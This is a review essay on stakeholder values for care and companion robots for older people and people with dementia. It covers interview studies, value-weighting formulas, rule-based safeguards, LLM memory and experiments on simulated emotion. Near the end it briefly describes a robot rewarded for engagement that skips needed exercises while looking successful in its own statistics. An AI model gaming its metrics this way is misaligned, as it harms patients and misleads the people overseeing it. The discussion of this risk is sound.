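Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot that would get residents of a Swiss nursing home to therapy on time. Its six tasks would be to receive the assignment, find the resident, remind her of the appointment, guide her to the therapy room, stay in contact with her on the way, and hand her over to the therapist. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they described what mattered to them in each task, as staff do it now and as a robot might do it. They then chose the three most important values for each task from 14 cards. In a separate group discussion, three residents watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the job, with a care worker present.

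The participants' answers added eight values to the 14 on the cards, including individuality, collaboration and efficiency. Of these 22, participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy was well down the list, but this doesn't mean they cared little about it. Zhong and Schmiedel explain that it came up mostly when a resident refused therapy, while safety was a concern throughout. The same people might rank the values differently for a pill-reminder robot, where refusal is the main problem.

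All the groups thought a resident should be allowed to refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. Staff have learned from experience which approach works with which resident. One therapist said, "We always try to motivate the residents at least twice", and doubted that a robot could tell when another two sentences might help and when they would be pointless. Two relatives thought the robot should show some authority, as long as it was polite, because residents might otherwise ignore it. Residents thought a respectful robot would accept their decisions.

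Therapists also wanted to know about each refusal so that they could step in. Zhong and Schmiedel present this as a compromise, since the robot accepts the resident's answer and the staff can still look after her health. But a resident who says no to the robot could then get a visit from a therapist, who may be more persuasive. The visit could be a burden or a kindness, depending on the therapist, who can at least ask why she refused.

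*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports a larger study, with 123 people in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain. Some groups consisted of older people, some of relatives and friends who cared for them, and some of paid carers. The participants discussed invented cases without having seen Draper and Sorell's earlier ranking, which put autonomy first. In one case, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, ignores the robot's suggestions to walk about and then tells her nurse that she is moving more. In another, the daughter of 89-year-old Frank wants the robot to interest him in an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends.

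Most participants tried to find an outcome that everyone could accept. Older people looked for a compromise, such as Frank trying the forum once, and if that failed they tended to side with him. Relatives and friends relied on persuasion but expected to give in eventually. One participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that Frank would come across the forum. Paid carers preferred to negotiate and were less willing to make concessions.

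Participants doubted that a robot could persuade people in this way, and many wanted a person to do it instead. They also worried that a machine that never gets tired could wear someone down until they complied. One older participant called repeated prompts "very Big Brother-ish". Others argued that Marie had agreed to have the robot, so she should pay some attention to it. One of them assumed that nobody had made her choose between the robot and a care home. But another participant proposed giving users that choice and having them sign an agreement to accept the robot instead of moving into a home, although a signature obtained that way would be poor evidence that someone wanted to be prompted.

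In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) presented the pill dilemma to 25 medical staff and 22 paid care workers in South Korea. In it, Mr K ignores his robot's reminders because his lunchtime medication makes him very sleepy. Both groups opposed stopping at his first refusal, and many participants said the robot should offer the medication at least three times. Kim and colleagues therefore designed their own robot, a teddy bear called Dori, to stop after three prompts and send a record to the family and medical staff. But if the record showed only a missed pill, it would leave out Mr K's good reason for refusing, and a doctor who knew that reason might change the dose or the time.

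### When safety comes first

In the Swiss nursing home, residents wanted to decide whether the robot should also accompany them back from therapy. One didn't want to have to tell it where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. Caregivers worried that some residents can't judge the danger of walking alone and that staff might then be unable to find them, and one said that "safety comes first" in this situation.

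Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. That seems right for residents who understand the risk, but it is less reassuring for confused residents, the group the caregivers were worried about, because they could fall or get lost before anyone arrives. The robot would need information about which residents have the capacity to make this decision, and staff would probably have to provide it.

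The focus groups were firmer about falls. Draper and Sorell asked them about Louis, a 75-year-old who falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. He once lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, but he still doesn't want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law whenever he falls. In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help even if he objected. Participants would let him choose whom the robot called and give him time to get up first (one paid carer suggested ten minutes), but they wouldn't let him turn the alarm off completely.

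This is stricter than the two philosophers' original position, which only sometimes allowed a robot to report a fall against the user's wishes. The philosophers concluded that safety might matter more than they had thought. Participants were much more tolerant of Louis's online poker. They didn't think relatives were entitled to interfere with how he lived just because it might cost them an inheritance. Some would still have let the robot block gambling sites, since he could gamble elsewhere.

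Part of the reaction to Louis's falls came from some participants picturing the robot as a person who did nothing while he lay on the floor. They might object less if he left a pendant alarm in a drawer, even though he would be in the same danger.

Draper and Sorell wrote their cases to bring out conflicts between six values they had already chosen, and they acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. It is therefore not very surprising that participants recognised those values. The response to Louis is more informative because it went against Draper and Sorell's own ranking.

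### Who may watch, and who may know

The Korean medical staff and care workers disagreed most about a camera in a bathroom. Kim and colleagues asked them about Mr A, who has nearly fallen twice and leaves the bathroom door open so the robot can monitor him, but doesn't want it to watch him undress. Asked whether the robot should stop filming immediately if he told it to, medical staff averaged 5.28 in favour and care workers 3.82, apparently on a seven-point scale. Care workers agreed more strongly that filming was a proper part of care, averaging 5.23 against 3.96 for medical staff. Kim and colleagues think care workers saw observation as part of their job, like giving medication or keeping records.

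Both groups agreed that "older adults or their families" should be able to change the robot's settings. That wording leaves open whose instruction counts when Mr A wants the camera off and his son wants it on. Kim and colleagues explicitly assumed that older people and their families would have the same goals, and didn't ask any older people.

Their technical solution was for Dori to work out the positions of a person's joints from the camera image and use only those coordinates. This would prevent other people from seeing pictures of Mr A undressed. But the robot would still track him as he undressed, which he had asked it not to do. He might accept this if someone explained it to him, but only he could say whether he would.

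In Switzerland, people disagreed about what the robot should discuss with residents. Everyone wanted it to chat about the resident's interests, and residents seemed willing to let it know about their hobbies and former jobs. All three relatives opposed giving it information about the family. One said talking about the family could be misinterpreted and might hurt someone. Some caregivers also thought family and health were unsuitable topics for a hallway, where others could overhear.

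One bystander and one relative suggested that the robot should learn only from what the resident told it. The bystander said it would be irritating if the robot knew where she lived without her having told it. Zhong and Schmiedel go further and recommend that the robot change the subject when a resident brings up something sensitive, such as her family. This would protect the relatives, but it would also stop a woman from talking to the robot about her daughter when she wanted to. That seems to give relatives too much control over her conversation, especially if the robot could keep what she said private.

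Keeping what residents tell a robot confidential might be difficult. One resident was convinced that anything said to the robot would stay private. Caregivers generally agreed, except for information about residents' physical and psychological condition, which may be what residents most want to keep private. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot ask for consent before passing on such information. Participants in the focus groups were fairly relaxed about health professionals seeing a robot's records but didn't want relatives to have the same access. Some paid carers feared that the robot would spy on them, while another liked the idea that patients couldn't "cheat" when it reported their measurements.

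### Mistaking a robot for a person

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, asked a much larger group about deception. In June 2020, they emailed a survey to 2,434 volunteers on a research panel in Oregon and analysed 825 of the replies. The respondents' average age was 64. About 95% were white, 42% had at least a master's degree, and most were confident with computers.

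Respondents saw pictures of ElliQ and a similar product, then said whether a talking artificial companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely. They then imagined having dementia and said how comfortable they would be with their main supporter letting them believe "that an artificial companion is a real human".

| Answer | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
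| It would probably or definitely make me less lonely | 42% | 24% | 31% |
| It probably or definitely wouldn't | 58% | 76% | 69% |
| I would be somewhat or very comfortable with the deception | 36% | 27% | 31% |
| I would be somewhat or very uncomfortable with it | 64% | 73% | 69% |

Older respondents were more sceptical on both questions, although a single survey can't show whether people become more sceptical with age or whether the generations differ. People who were highly confident with computers had about twice the odds of being more comfortable with the deception. Respondents who reported memory problems were no more or less comfortable than the others.

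The deception question concerned an extreme mistake, believing that a robot is human. A woman who knows that ElliQ is a machine but believes that it is fond of her isn't making that mistake, so the results barely apply to her. They also barely apply to robotic seals and cats. Respondents were also predicting how they would feel with dementia, and Rebecca Dresser thought healthy people might get such predictions wrong. Some acknowledged this in their comments, including sixteen who expected that they would have no opinion or wouldn't care by then.

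The answers are more useful as advance wishes. About seven in ten respondents would rather someone they rely on didn't let them make this mistake, but three in ten wouldn't much mind. Care providers therefore can't safely assume either answer, and have good reason to ask people soon after a diagnosis, while they can still explain what they want.

### Carers who speak for users

Family carers sometimes want the features that could cause such a mistake. For *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow* (2019), Moharana, Panduro and colleagues spent six months working with people involved in dementia care, including workshops in which 13 family caregivers designed robots. Ten were looking after a husband or wife. More than half wanted the robot to speak in their own voice. One woman wanted a pill robot to have the voice of her relative's doctor, because he disliked taking medicine and she already mentioned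 the doctor to persuade him.

Several caregivers wanted the robot to be the "bad guy". One of them, Kenneth, had a wife with dementia, cancer and diabetes who wanted more than ten popsicles a day. He imagined a robot that would bring her a couple and then firmly refuse to bring more, so he wouldn't have to argue with her. Five of the ten robots designed in the workshops were mainly for dealing with repeated questions. But one caregiver designed a jukebox robot that would get her and her husband dancing.

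What caregivers wanted also changed as the dementia progressed. In the early stages they wanted a robot that stayed in the background and helped them do things with the person they cared for. In the later stages they were exhausted and wanted it to take over some of the contact so they could rest. Sparrow and Sparrow had predicted that managers would replace human company with robots to save money, but here the caregivers themselves wanted some of that replacement. A few hours' relief might make them kinder company for the rest of the day, but Moharana and colleagues warn that losing human contact could harm the person with dementia.

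Kenneth may have been right about the popsicles, but the researchers heard his account and not his wife's. She might have said that popsicles were one of the few pleasures she had left. A proxy can know someone very well and still have interests of their own, such as getting some sleep or putting an end to arguments.

More recent studies also begin with proxies. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025) concerns a robot that would lead activities to keep people with dementia mentally active. The researchers interviewed 14 caregivers, therapists and psychologists. They left people with dementia out of this first phase because the idea of a social robot might be hard to understand and several interviews could be stressful. The reasons are considerate, but leaving these people out means that others decide what the robot is for before its users see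 it. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) also rests on 14 interviews with carers and professionals. The two papers' methods are so similar that the participants may be the same people.

Professionals notice things that users may not report. In the 2025 paper, three of them said that most people with dementia spend much of their time alone, apart from a one-hour visit each day. But to find out where proxies and users disagree, researchers have to ask both about the same situation, as the Swiss and European studies did. In both studies, paid carers were more willing than older people to persist after a refusal, although the groups largely agreed about falls. The Korean results, which come only from staff, may therefore overstate how much monitoring and prompting older people would accept.

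### Children and teenagers

Researchers have asked far less often about children. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 papers on values and social robots in healthcare, education and homes. Only five were mainly about education, and only three included people such as parents, teachers or carers alongside the robots' users.

Abbo and colleagues used the review, and discussions with experts in ethics and philosophy, to build the HRI Value Compass, a website for researchers in human-robot interaction. It lists 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Twenty researchers tried it in a pilot study. It is a useful checklist for designers, but it mainly reflects academics' concerns, and Abbo and colleagues say that children, parents and caregivers might see things differently.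 For example, it lists attachment only as a threat to autonomy, but a child who loves her robot might consider that attachment the best thing about having it.

The Compass uses "autonomy" to mean freedom of thought, and puts physical freedom under "agency". On the Swiss cards, autonomy included acting on one's decisions. Comparing autonomy's ranking across studies can therefore be misleading.

*Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2023) reports on focus groups in northern Italy with 17 people, five aged 15 and 12 aged 20 to 29. Working mostly in small groups, they produced 12 designs for a home robot that understands human values. They worried most that the robot might hurt someone, and next about privacy. Abbo and Belpaeme concluded that participants were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their own values.

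For nine of the designs, participants wanted an owner or administrator to be in charge when people gave the robot conflicting orders. In a family, that would probably be a parent, so a teenager's privacy would depend on the parent's settings. One participant suggested a better way to handle small disputes, which was for the robot to ask why people disagreed. If one person told it to clear the table and another told it not to, it might learn that someone wanted another glass of water. These groups' answers aren't evidence of what a seven-year-old would want or what her parents would allow.

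### Once the robot is in the house

People who have never lived with a robot have to guess how they would treat one. A resident who picks the privacy card in an interview may tell the robot all about her family once she likes it. Another may welcome the idea of reminders but tire of them within a week. The Swiss residents had seen a robot demonstrate its job, but a demonstration can't reproduce months of being fetched for therapy. Five residents are also too few to show how common any of these views are. Larger surveys would give better estimates, but respondents would still be guessing about life with a robot.

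In *Co-STAR* (2026), a robot offered cognitive stimulation therapy to people with dementia in their homes for one week. Those who lived with caregivers completed 4.3 sessions on average, compared with 2.8 for those who lived alone. The numbers varied so much from person to person that the difference may not mean much, but the interviews suggest a reason for it. Caregivers often started the sessions and kept them going. One account includes the remark "She wouldn't have done it on her own". The number of completed sessions therefore partly reflects what the caregiver wanted.

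Ray, a participant, wasn't very interested in the robot. He regularly saw his children and friends, and professional carers came three times a day. If interviewed beforehand, he might reasonably have said he didn't need one. But during one session the robot showed him a motorbike and asked whether he had ever ridden one. The researchers give this as an example of how sessions could lead to conversations in which caregivers heard memories that were new to them.

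## How a robot can learn a person's values within fixed limits

A robot that kept track of moments like Ray's conversation about the motorbike could gradually learn what he cares about and change its behaviour to suit him. It would also need limits that stay the same whatever it learns about him. Engineers have proposed several ways to combine this learning with such limits, but they have mostly tested them in simulations, on recordings or with healthy young adults.

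### Scoring actions and ruling some out

Take the woman who refuses her blood-pressure pill at eight in the morning. A robot that adapted to her values could respond in six steps:

1. It observes that she said no, and perhaps that she hasn't eaten yet.
2. It updates its user model, which includes an estimate of how much she cares about each of several values.
3. It lists what it could do next and scores how well each action would serve each value.
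4. It crosses out any action that a safeguard forbids.
5. It carries out the best action left.
6. It notes what happens, such as whether she takes the pill at ten, and updates the user model again.

A simple formula covers the choice in the middle. For each permitted action, the robot multiplies the user's weight for a value by the action's score on that value, then adds up the results:

total for action *a* = *w*₁ × *s*₁(*a*) + *w*₂ × *s*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ × *s*ₙ(*a*)

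Each *w* is the importance of one value to this user, and the weights add up to 1. Each *s*(*a*) is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well action *a* serves that value. The robot chooses the permitted action with the highest total.

In this invented example, the robot can remind the user again, wait, or tell a nurse. Anna cares most about running her own life, so her weights are 0.6 for autonomy, 0.3 for health and 0.1 for privacy. Beth cares most about her health, so her weights are 0.2 for autonomy, 0.7 for health and 0.1 for privacy.

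| Action | Autonomy score | Health score | Privacy score | Total for Anna | Total for Beth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remind again | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Tell the nurse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

For Anna, waiting scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.76, so the robot waits. For Beth, telling the nurse scores only slightly higher than reminding her again, so the robot tells the nurse. If it had estimated her weights as 0.23 for autonomy and 0.67 for health, it would have reminded her again. No robot can measure someone's values that precisely, so when two totals are this close, it should probably ask the person before it contacts anyone.

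Now suppose a clinician has decided that the pill can't wait past noon. At noon, the robot rules out waiting, even though waiting has Anna's highest total. Her values still determine which remaining option it chooses, so it reminds her again (0.54) instead of involving the nurse (0.35).

If a designer treated safety as one more thing to weigh, the robot could, for example, lower waiting's health score from 0.4 to zero at noon and leave every action available. Waiting would still total 0.64 for Anna, so the robot would keep waiting all afternoon. Raising the weight on health enough to stop this would also make Anna's other values count for less all morning.

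Hard limits also cause problems. If Anna has the capacity to refuse the pill and has decided to, a reminder at noon is just nagging, so the clinician needs a way to record her decision and lift the limit. The limit also doesn't ensure that anyone finds out about the missed pill. And limits can conflict. If the robot may not wait past noon, prompt her more than three times, or tell the nurse without her consent, it has no permitted action left after the third refusal, so somebody has to decide in advance what it should do then.

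The scores also reflect somebody's opinion. Telling the nurse may deserve 0.1 for autonomy if Anna would hate it, but a much higher score if she asked the robot to do it.

Dignum, Dignum and colleagues observe in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* that programmers have often settled such conflicts more crudely, by listing a robot's plans in a fixed order of priority. They argue that an older person's companion robot should base its decisions on that person's values while following the doctor's care plan. They compare this to ordering a pizza, where the customer decides whether to order but doesn't set the price. The comparison works only if the older person accepted the care plan, because a competent patient can turn down a plan just as a customer who dislikes the price can go without pizza.

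### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

Limits can also come from ethicists' judgements about cases like Anna's. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, describes an eldercare robot that follows a principle learned from such judgements. Before applying the principle, the robot scores its options on duties such as preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Their *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017) includes a table that lists scores on seven duties for six actions, including reminding, warning and notifying.

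The robot compares actions using a general principle instead of adding up these scores. Ethicists judge cases in which one action is better than another, and a computer uses inductive logic programming to search for a principle that agrees with their verdicts. This principle determines whether one action is preferable to another. The robot uses it to rank all its options, then carries out the top one.

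Suppose the ethicists say that the robot should wait when a missed dose would do little harm, but notify someone when it would do serious harm. The computer might derive a principle that the robot should notify someone whenever the harm would exceed a certain level, however much the patient objects. That threshold is a safeguard, because the patient's autonomy can't outweigh any harm above it.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), by the same three researchers, reports running the method on a simulated robot and a real one. They also argue that such a principle can justify the robot's behaviour. A carer who wants to know why the robot called the nurse could look up the condition that made calling preferable, which is harder with a list of weights that changes every day.

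These tests show that a robot can apply a learned principle, but not whether patients would accept its decisions. The priorities come from the ethicists, so the robot would treat Anna and Beth the same way in the same circumstances. That makes the method better suited to setting limits for everyone than to learning what one person cares about.

### Rules with exceptions

Clinicians, lawyers and other people who know the setting can also write the limits. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for producing SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them.

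The writers start with broad principles, such as dignity. They work out which of the robot's abilities are relevant to each principle and draft simple rules. Under dignity, for instance, the robot should call a user Professor or Rabbi if she prefers that title, and let her make her own tea if she has said she wants to. The writers then look for concerns that these rules raise, try to settle any conflicts between the rules, and add the necessary exceptions.

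Suppose the robot's rule is to remind her when the pill is due, unless she is asleep, in which case it waits, unless it is past noon, in which case it wakes her. Each "unless" introduces a defeater, a fact that cancels or changes the instruction before it. In ordinary logic, a valid conclusion still holds when new facts are added. Here, learning that she is asleep cancels the conclusion that the robot should remind her. Townsend and colleagues therefore use non-monotonic logic, in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions.

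Some exceptions to a robot's rules can depend on the user's wishes. In one example, the robot keeps sensitive information confidential unless the user permits it to share. A rule like this could apply to everyone, and the robot could still learn how much each person minds an interruption or a second reminder.

Townsend and colleagues accept that talking to everyone involved may reveal deeper disagreement than expected, and that some moral conflicts may have no solution. They illustrate the method with a robot, still under development at the time, that helps people get dressed. They describe their work as a proof of concept that leaves aside many practical difficulties.

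Later work automates some of the checking. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (2025) introduces a language for writing such rules and their defeaters, along with ways to check that the rules are consistent and that a robot's design obeys them. Such a check could show that Anna's three limits leave the robot with nothing to do before it reaches her home, but it couldn't show that noon was the right time limit.

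Other safeguards concern how people treat each other. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for a robot that mediates between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. Parkinson's can stiffen the face, so a caregiver may think a patient is bored or hostile when he isn't. When the governor detects a sign that one of them is losing dignity, such as a raised voice, it makes the robot step in. Shim and Arkin tried it on staged conversations. In a real home, a caregiver who felt watched might switch it off.

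*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, presents a more recent design from Arkin's laboratory. The design stores cases from several ethical theories because people disagree about which theory is right. The paper applies it to an exercise in which older adults practise sorting pills and the robot has to decide whether to give them false encouragement. Some people might welcome such encouragement, but those who go on to sort their own medicine need to know how often they make mistakes.

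### Language models with memories and monitors

An LLM might not need numerical weights to represent a person's values. In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme plan a home robot whose LLM would describe these values in ordinary text, such as "likes to decide for herself when to take her medicine". The robot could then use this description to interpret unforeseen situations. But nobody can verify an LLM's reasoning step by step, and the models that Abbo and Belpaeme have tested lean towards Western values to varying degrees. They are considering a formal model of values as an alternative, and say that modelling and learning values remain significant challenges.

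Such a robot also has to remember people from one conversation to the next, which an LLM can't do by itself. *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built for Kim, a humanoid robot head. The software turns what a user says into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it with an estimate of the user's emotion. When the user speaks again, the software finds the stored memories closest in meaning and adds them to the LLM's instructions.

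The robot ranks memories mostly by similarity, but each memory also has a strength score that can affect the order when memories are about equally similar. A memory gets up to 3 points for being new, which fade over ten days, and up to 1.5 for recent use, which fade over twenty. Each retrieval also adds points that never fade. Strong emotion can raise the total score by about 70%.

Suppose a man used to love ramen but has just told the robot that ramen now upsets his stomach. The old and new memories may match a question about dinner almost equally well. If the robot has already retrieved the old memory nine times, that memory has a permanent 4.6 points, while the new one starts with 4.5 (assuming neither carries much emotion). The LLM may well receive both and detect the conflict, but the old memory still ranks higher.

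Aschenbrenner and colleagues tested the memory with 43 people, mostly students. They collected six facts about each person, such as a comfort food and a dream holiday, and entered them by hand. A week later, the participants watched videos of Kim answering with and without these facts. They rated the version with memory as warmer and more trustworthy, and no more disturbing. But personal details such as a liking for ramen didn't make Kim any more reliable. If people with dementia responded in the same way, a few remembered details could make them trust a robot's medical advice more than they should.

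In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, Liu, Vu and Liu (2026) put more effort into limiting what their robot can do. The LLM in the wheeled robot can choose from only five actions: accompany the user, go to a known room, fetch something, alert staff or stop. Software blocks any invalid instruction and has the robot ask the user what they meant. A second AI model monitors camera images for falls and can stop the robot whatever the conversation is about.

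In a simulated care facility, the robot used an LLM and handled 84 of 90 spoken requests correctly, while a keyword system handled 44. The LLM did much better than the keyword system with indirect requests. When someone said "I'm thirsty", it went to fetch something nine times out of ten, and the other system never did. But Liu and colleagues decided in advance which responses were correct. For "My leg hurts", the correct response was to alert a nurse. Beth might be glad of that, but Anna might just want to sit down, and the robot has no user model to tell them apart.

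Ten people aged 20 to 30 also tried the robot and preferred it to two simpler versions. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the fall monitor but gave no figures for missed falls or false alarms. The monitor isn't fully independent, because after it stops the robot, the conversational LLM has to alert staff.

Other robots adapt to a user's abilities. *MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a robot dog with a tablet on its head. The robot estimates the severity of someone's Alzheimer's disease from how they speak, then an LLM picks suitable features, such as reminders, a fruit-matching game or family photos. When people described a picture, the system correctly classified 74% of the transcripts from people with Alzheimer's and 86% of those from healthy people. It got perfect scores on three other tasks, but an LLM had written the "healthy" answers for those, so the system may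 have learned only to recognise LLM-written text.

The severity estimate is also based on the system's confidence that someone has Alzheimer's, which doesn't measure how advanced the disease is. Smaili and colleagues use the estimate only to choose features and say it isn't a diagnosis. It would be a mistake to use such an estimate to decide whose refusals count, because with that error rate about one healthy person in seven could lose the right to say no.

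### When the robot gets the person wrong

In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) group the risks of personalising robots for people with dementia into unsafe care, loss of autonomy, social isolation and manipulative design. They worry about unsafe care mainly because robots may misjudge their users.

A new robot has no information about the person it serves, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Many learning methods have the robot try things and observe how the user reacts. This trial and error does little harm when the robot is choosing songs, but it could overstimulate or upset someone with dementia before the robot learned what to avoid. Carers and clinicians could teach the robot, but they are often overworked, as Kubota and colleagues point out. A robot with little information may also rely on stereotypes, for instance by speaking slowly to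 everyone over 80.

Refusals are particularly easy to misread. Suppose the robot moves 0.1 of weight from health to autonomy each time Beth refuses her pill. One week an infection leaves her confused, and she refuses twice because she doesn't recognise the pill. Her weights are now 0.4 for autonomy, 0.5 for health and 0.1 for privacy. Waiting totals 0.66, reminding her 0.60 and telling the nurse 0.51. Before these refusals the robot would have told the nurse, but now it waits even though she needs help. The noon limit would only partly correct the error, because the robot would remind her again but still wouldn't tell the nurse.

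A more cautious robot would ask her why, change the weights slowly, and get someone who knows her to confirm any large change. It would also need to consider the time of day, because many people with dementia become more confused and agitated in the late afternoon or evening, which clinicians call sundowning. Kubota and colleagues note that most learning methods assume preferences and abilities stay the same, so they handle both these daily swings and the long-term decline poorly.

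One remedy is for the robot to selectively forget some old information, which Andriella and colleagues recommend and which also protects privacy. But the robot should forget only its guesses based on behaviour. It should keep a person's explicit statements, with their dates, until she or someone acting for her withdraws them.

Sensing errors can add to the problem. Kubota and colleagues cite facial-analysis software that was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but much less accurate for those with it. A robot that relied on this software to recognise pain would make more mistakes with people who have dementia, who are also less able to say that they are in pain.

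A mistaken user model can also produce evidence that seems to support it. For example, a robot might conclude after two bad days that a man prefers easy puzzles. If it then gives him only easy ones, his success appears to confirm the guess. Andriella and colleagues warn that the robot's own measures can't reveal this error, because it is predicting his behaviour well. They suggest that the robot should sometimes try something different or ask whether its information is still right. Unexpected changes can be very stressful for some autistic children, so the robot should introduce them gradually and with a clinician's help.

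A robot that learns from proxies may accurately learn the wrong person's values. Kubota and colleagues give the example of a woman with dementia who enjoys baking, a caregiver who doesn't want her to use the oven, and a clinician who advises against desserts. If the robot averaged their instructions, it might settle on a compromise that none of them wanted. If it learned from whoever corrected it most often, the caregiver's wishes would gradually replace the woman's in her own user model. The model should therefore record whose wish each entry is. The caregiver could still overrule her on the oven, but the robot would keep a record that she wants to bake and could suggest a recipe that needs no oven.

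### When the robot gets the person right

Kubota and colleagues and Andriella and colleagues argue that accurate personalisation can also do harm. One of Kubota and colleagues' main examples is Kenneth's wife, who wants another popsicle. They suggest that a robot could explain why she can't have one, or distract her. It could distract her better if it knew which other treats and topics she liked. They acknowledge that this would still restrict her autonomy, even if she never noticed.

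A company could use the same knowledge for its own benefit. Kubota and colleagues imagine a robot that recommends a sponsor's meal kit and asks for the user's credit card number, which she readily gives. They also worry that the robot's designers could deliberately make it hard to switch off. A limit on selling would prevent the meal kit recommendation, but it wouldn't help if the designers had given the robot the wrong goal.

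A robot rewarded for keeping people engaged may learn to agree with them and avoid anything they find difficult. Andriella and colleagues describe how a rehabilitation robot could stick to comfortable exercises and skip the ones the patient needs. This would count as a success in the robot's own statistics. A better reward would depend on a goal the patient chose, such as climbing the stairs at home.

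Accurate user models also threaten privacy. Someone may agree to a microphone without realising that the robot can infer her mood or health from her voice and habits. A robot that reminds her aloud about an incontinence pill while her neighbour is visiting reveals something personal, even if its data never leaves the house. Andriella and colleagues therefore want users to see what the robot has inferred about them as well as what it has recorded.

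Andriella and colleagues also worry about dehumanisation, meaning that a robot could treat someone as a profile even if every entry in it was correct. Three weights don't fully describe Anna, and on some days she may want to be talked into something. They admit that the evidence for this risk is still mainly conceptual. It seems less urgent than manipulation, but it is a good reason to let users depart from what the robot predicts, for instance by making the robot easy to overrule.

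Consent given once, when the robot arrives, can't cover everything the robot will later learn. Kubota and colleagues recommend asking again at intervals, in a form that suits the person's stage of dementia, and treating signs of distress as a withdrawal of consent. This would also help limit manipulation, although a user who is fond of the robot may keep saying yes.

Andriella and colleagues describe a robot that would give memory training to people with mild cognitive impairment. It would adapt only the difficulty of the exercises, the number of reminders and the kind of encouragement. Users could choose a different exercise or turn the adaptation off, and therapists would regularly check its model of the user for mistakes. The robot would avoid emotional persuasion and store only the data the memory training required. It is only a proposed design, and it would adapt to abilities and preferences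 far more than to values. But it could go wrong in fewer ways than a companion robot that tried to learn everything about its user.

Even this robot could make people more dependent. If it chose every exercise well, they might stop choosing for themselves and lose confidence when it was taken away. Andriella and colleagues say that researchers need to measure autonomy, self-confidence and lasting skills directly, because a robot that saves people effort will look successful by most other measures. Researchers could test a pill reminder by turning it off for a few days, with a nurse checking, to see whether the user remembers her tablets as often as she did before she had the robot.

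## Controlled experiments on simulated emotion, disclosure and influence

Several teams have tested ethical worries about social robots with controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one thing about the robot, keeps the rest the same and compares what people do. They found that children mostly believe an adult who tells them a robot can't think or feel, but may still see the robot as a friend. Children also sometimes copy robots' wrong answers. Simulated emotion made little measurable difference to a small group of healthy older adults.

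### A robot that acts happy or sad

Critics of emotional deception fear that people will believe a robot's displays of feeling and grow attached to it. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues looked for both effects in two retirement villages (*Designing Ethical Social Robots*, 2020). Residents met the humanoid robot Pepper twice a week for four weeks. Each time, it talked to them for five to eight minutes about the wonders of the ancient and modern world.

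The emotive version of Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger gestures when the content was happy, and did the opposite when the content was sad. Ten people had four sessions with this version and four with a neutral one, in either order. Four others met only the neutral version. The researchers scripted the conversations, and a hidden experimenter told the robot when to continue. If someone described a trip to Greece she had enjoyed, Pepper replied "That sounds nice" and went on with the lesson.

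Participants filled in questionnaires after the fourth and eighth sessions and at a final meeting without the robot. They rated how useful, enjoyable, trustworthy and humanlike they found Pepper, and how attached they were to it. Among the ten who met both versions, the emotive behaviour made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Average attachment was low to medium and didn't grow over the four weeks.

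The ten did see Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did, and agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". These differences are weak evidence. Van Maris and colleagues compared the groups on 13 scales and nine separate statements about attachment, so chance could easily produce one or two significant results. The comparison group also had only four people.

Two participants were highly attached to Pepper at the first measurement and stayed that way. Both had met the emotive version, but so had ten of the 14 participants overall, so chance alone would produce this result about half the time. More worryingly, highly attached people also trusted the robot more, averaging 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for those with low attachment. A reassuring average can hide one or two people who are already at risk of relying on the robot too much.

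In the final interviews, three of the 14 called Pepper deceptive, but none of them minded. They thought it would otherwise have been too much like a machine. The interviewer had first given a definition by which a robot deceives people when it displays emotions, which favoured a yes. The other 11 still said no, mainly because they thought of Pepper as a machine or a tool. Nine of the 14 wanted to use it every day, so at least six of them wanted this without finding it deceptive. That counts somewhat against Sparrow and Sparrow's view that people enjoy such robots because they believe something false. But 13 of the participants were married or in a relationship and said they weren't lonely, so they had little need of comfort from a robot.

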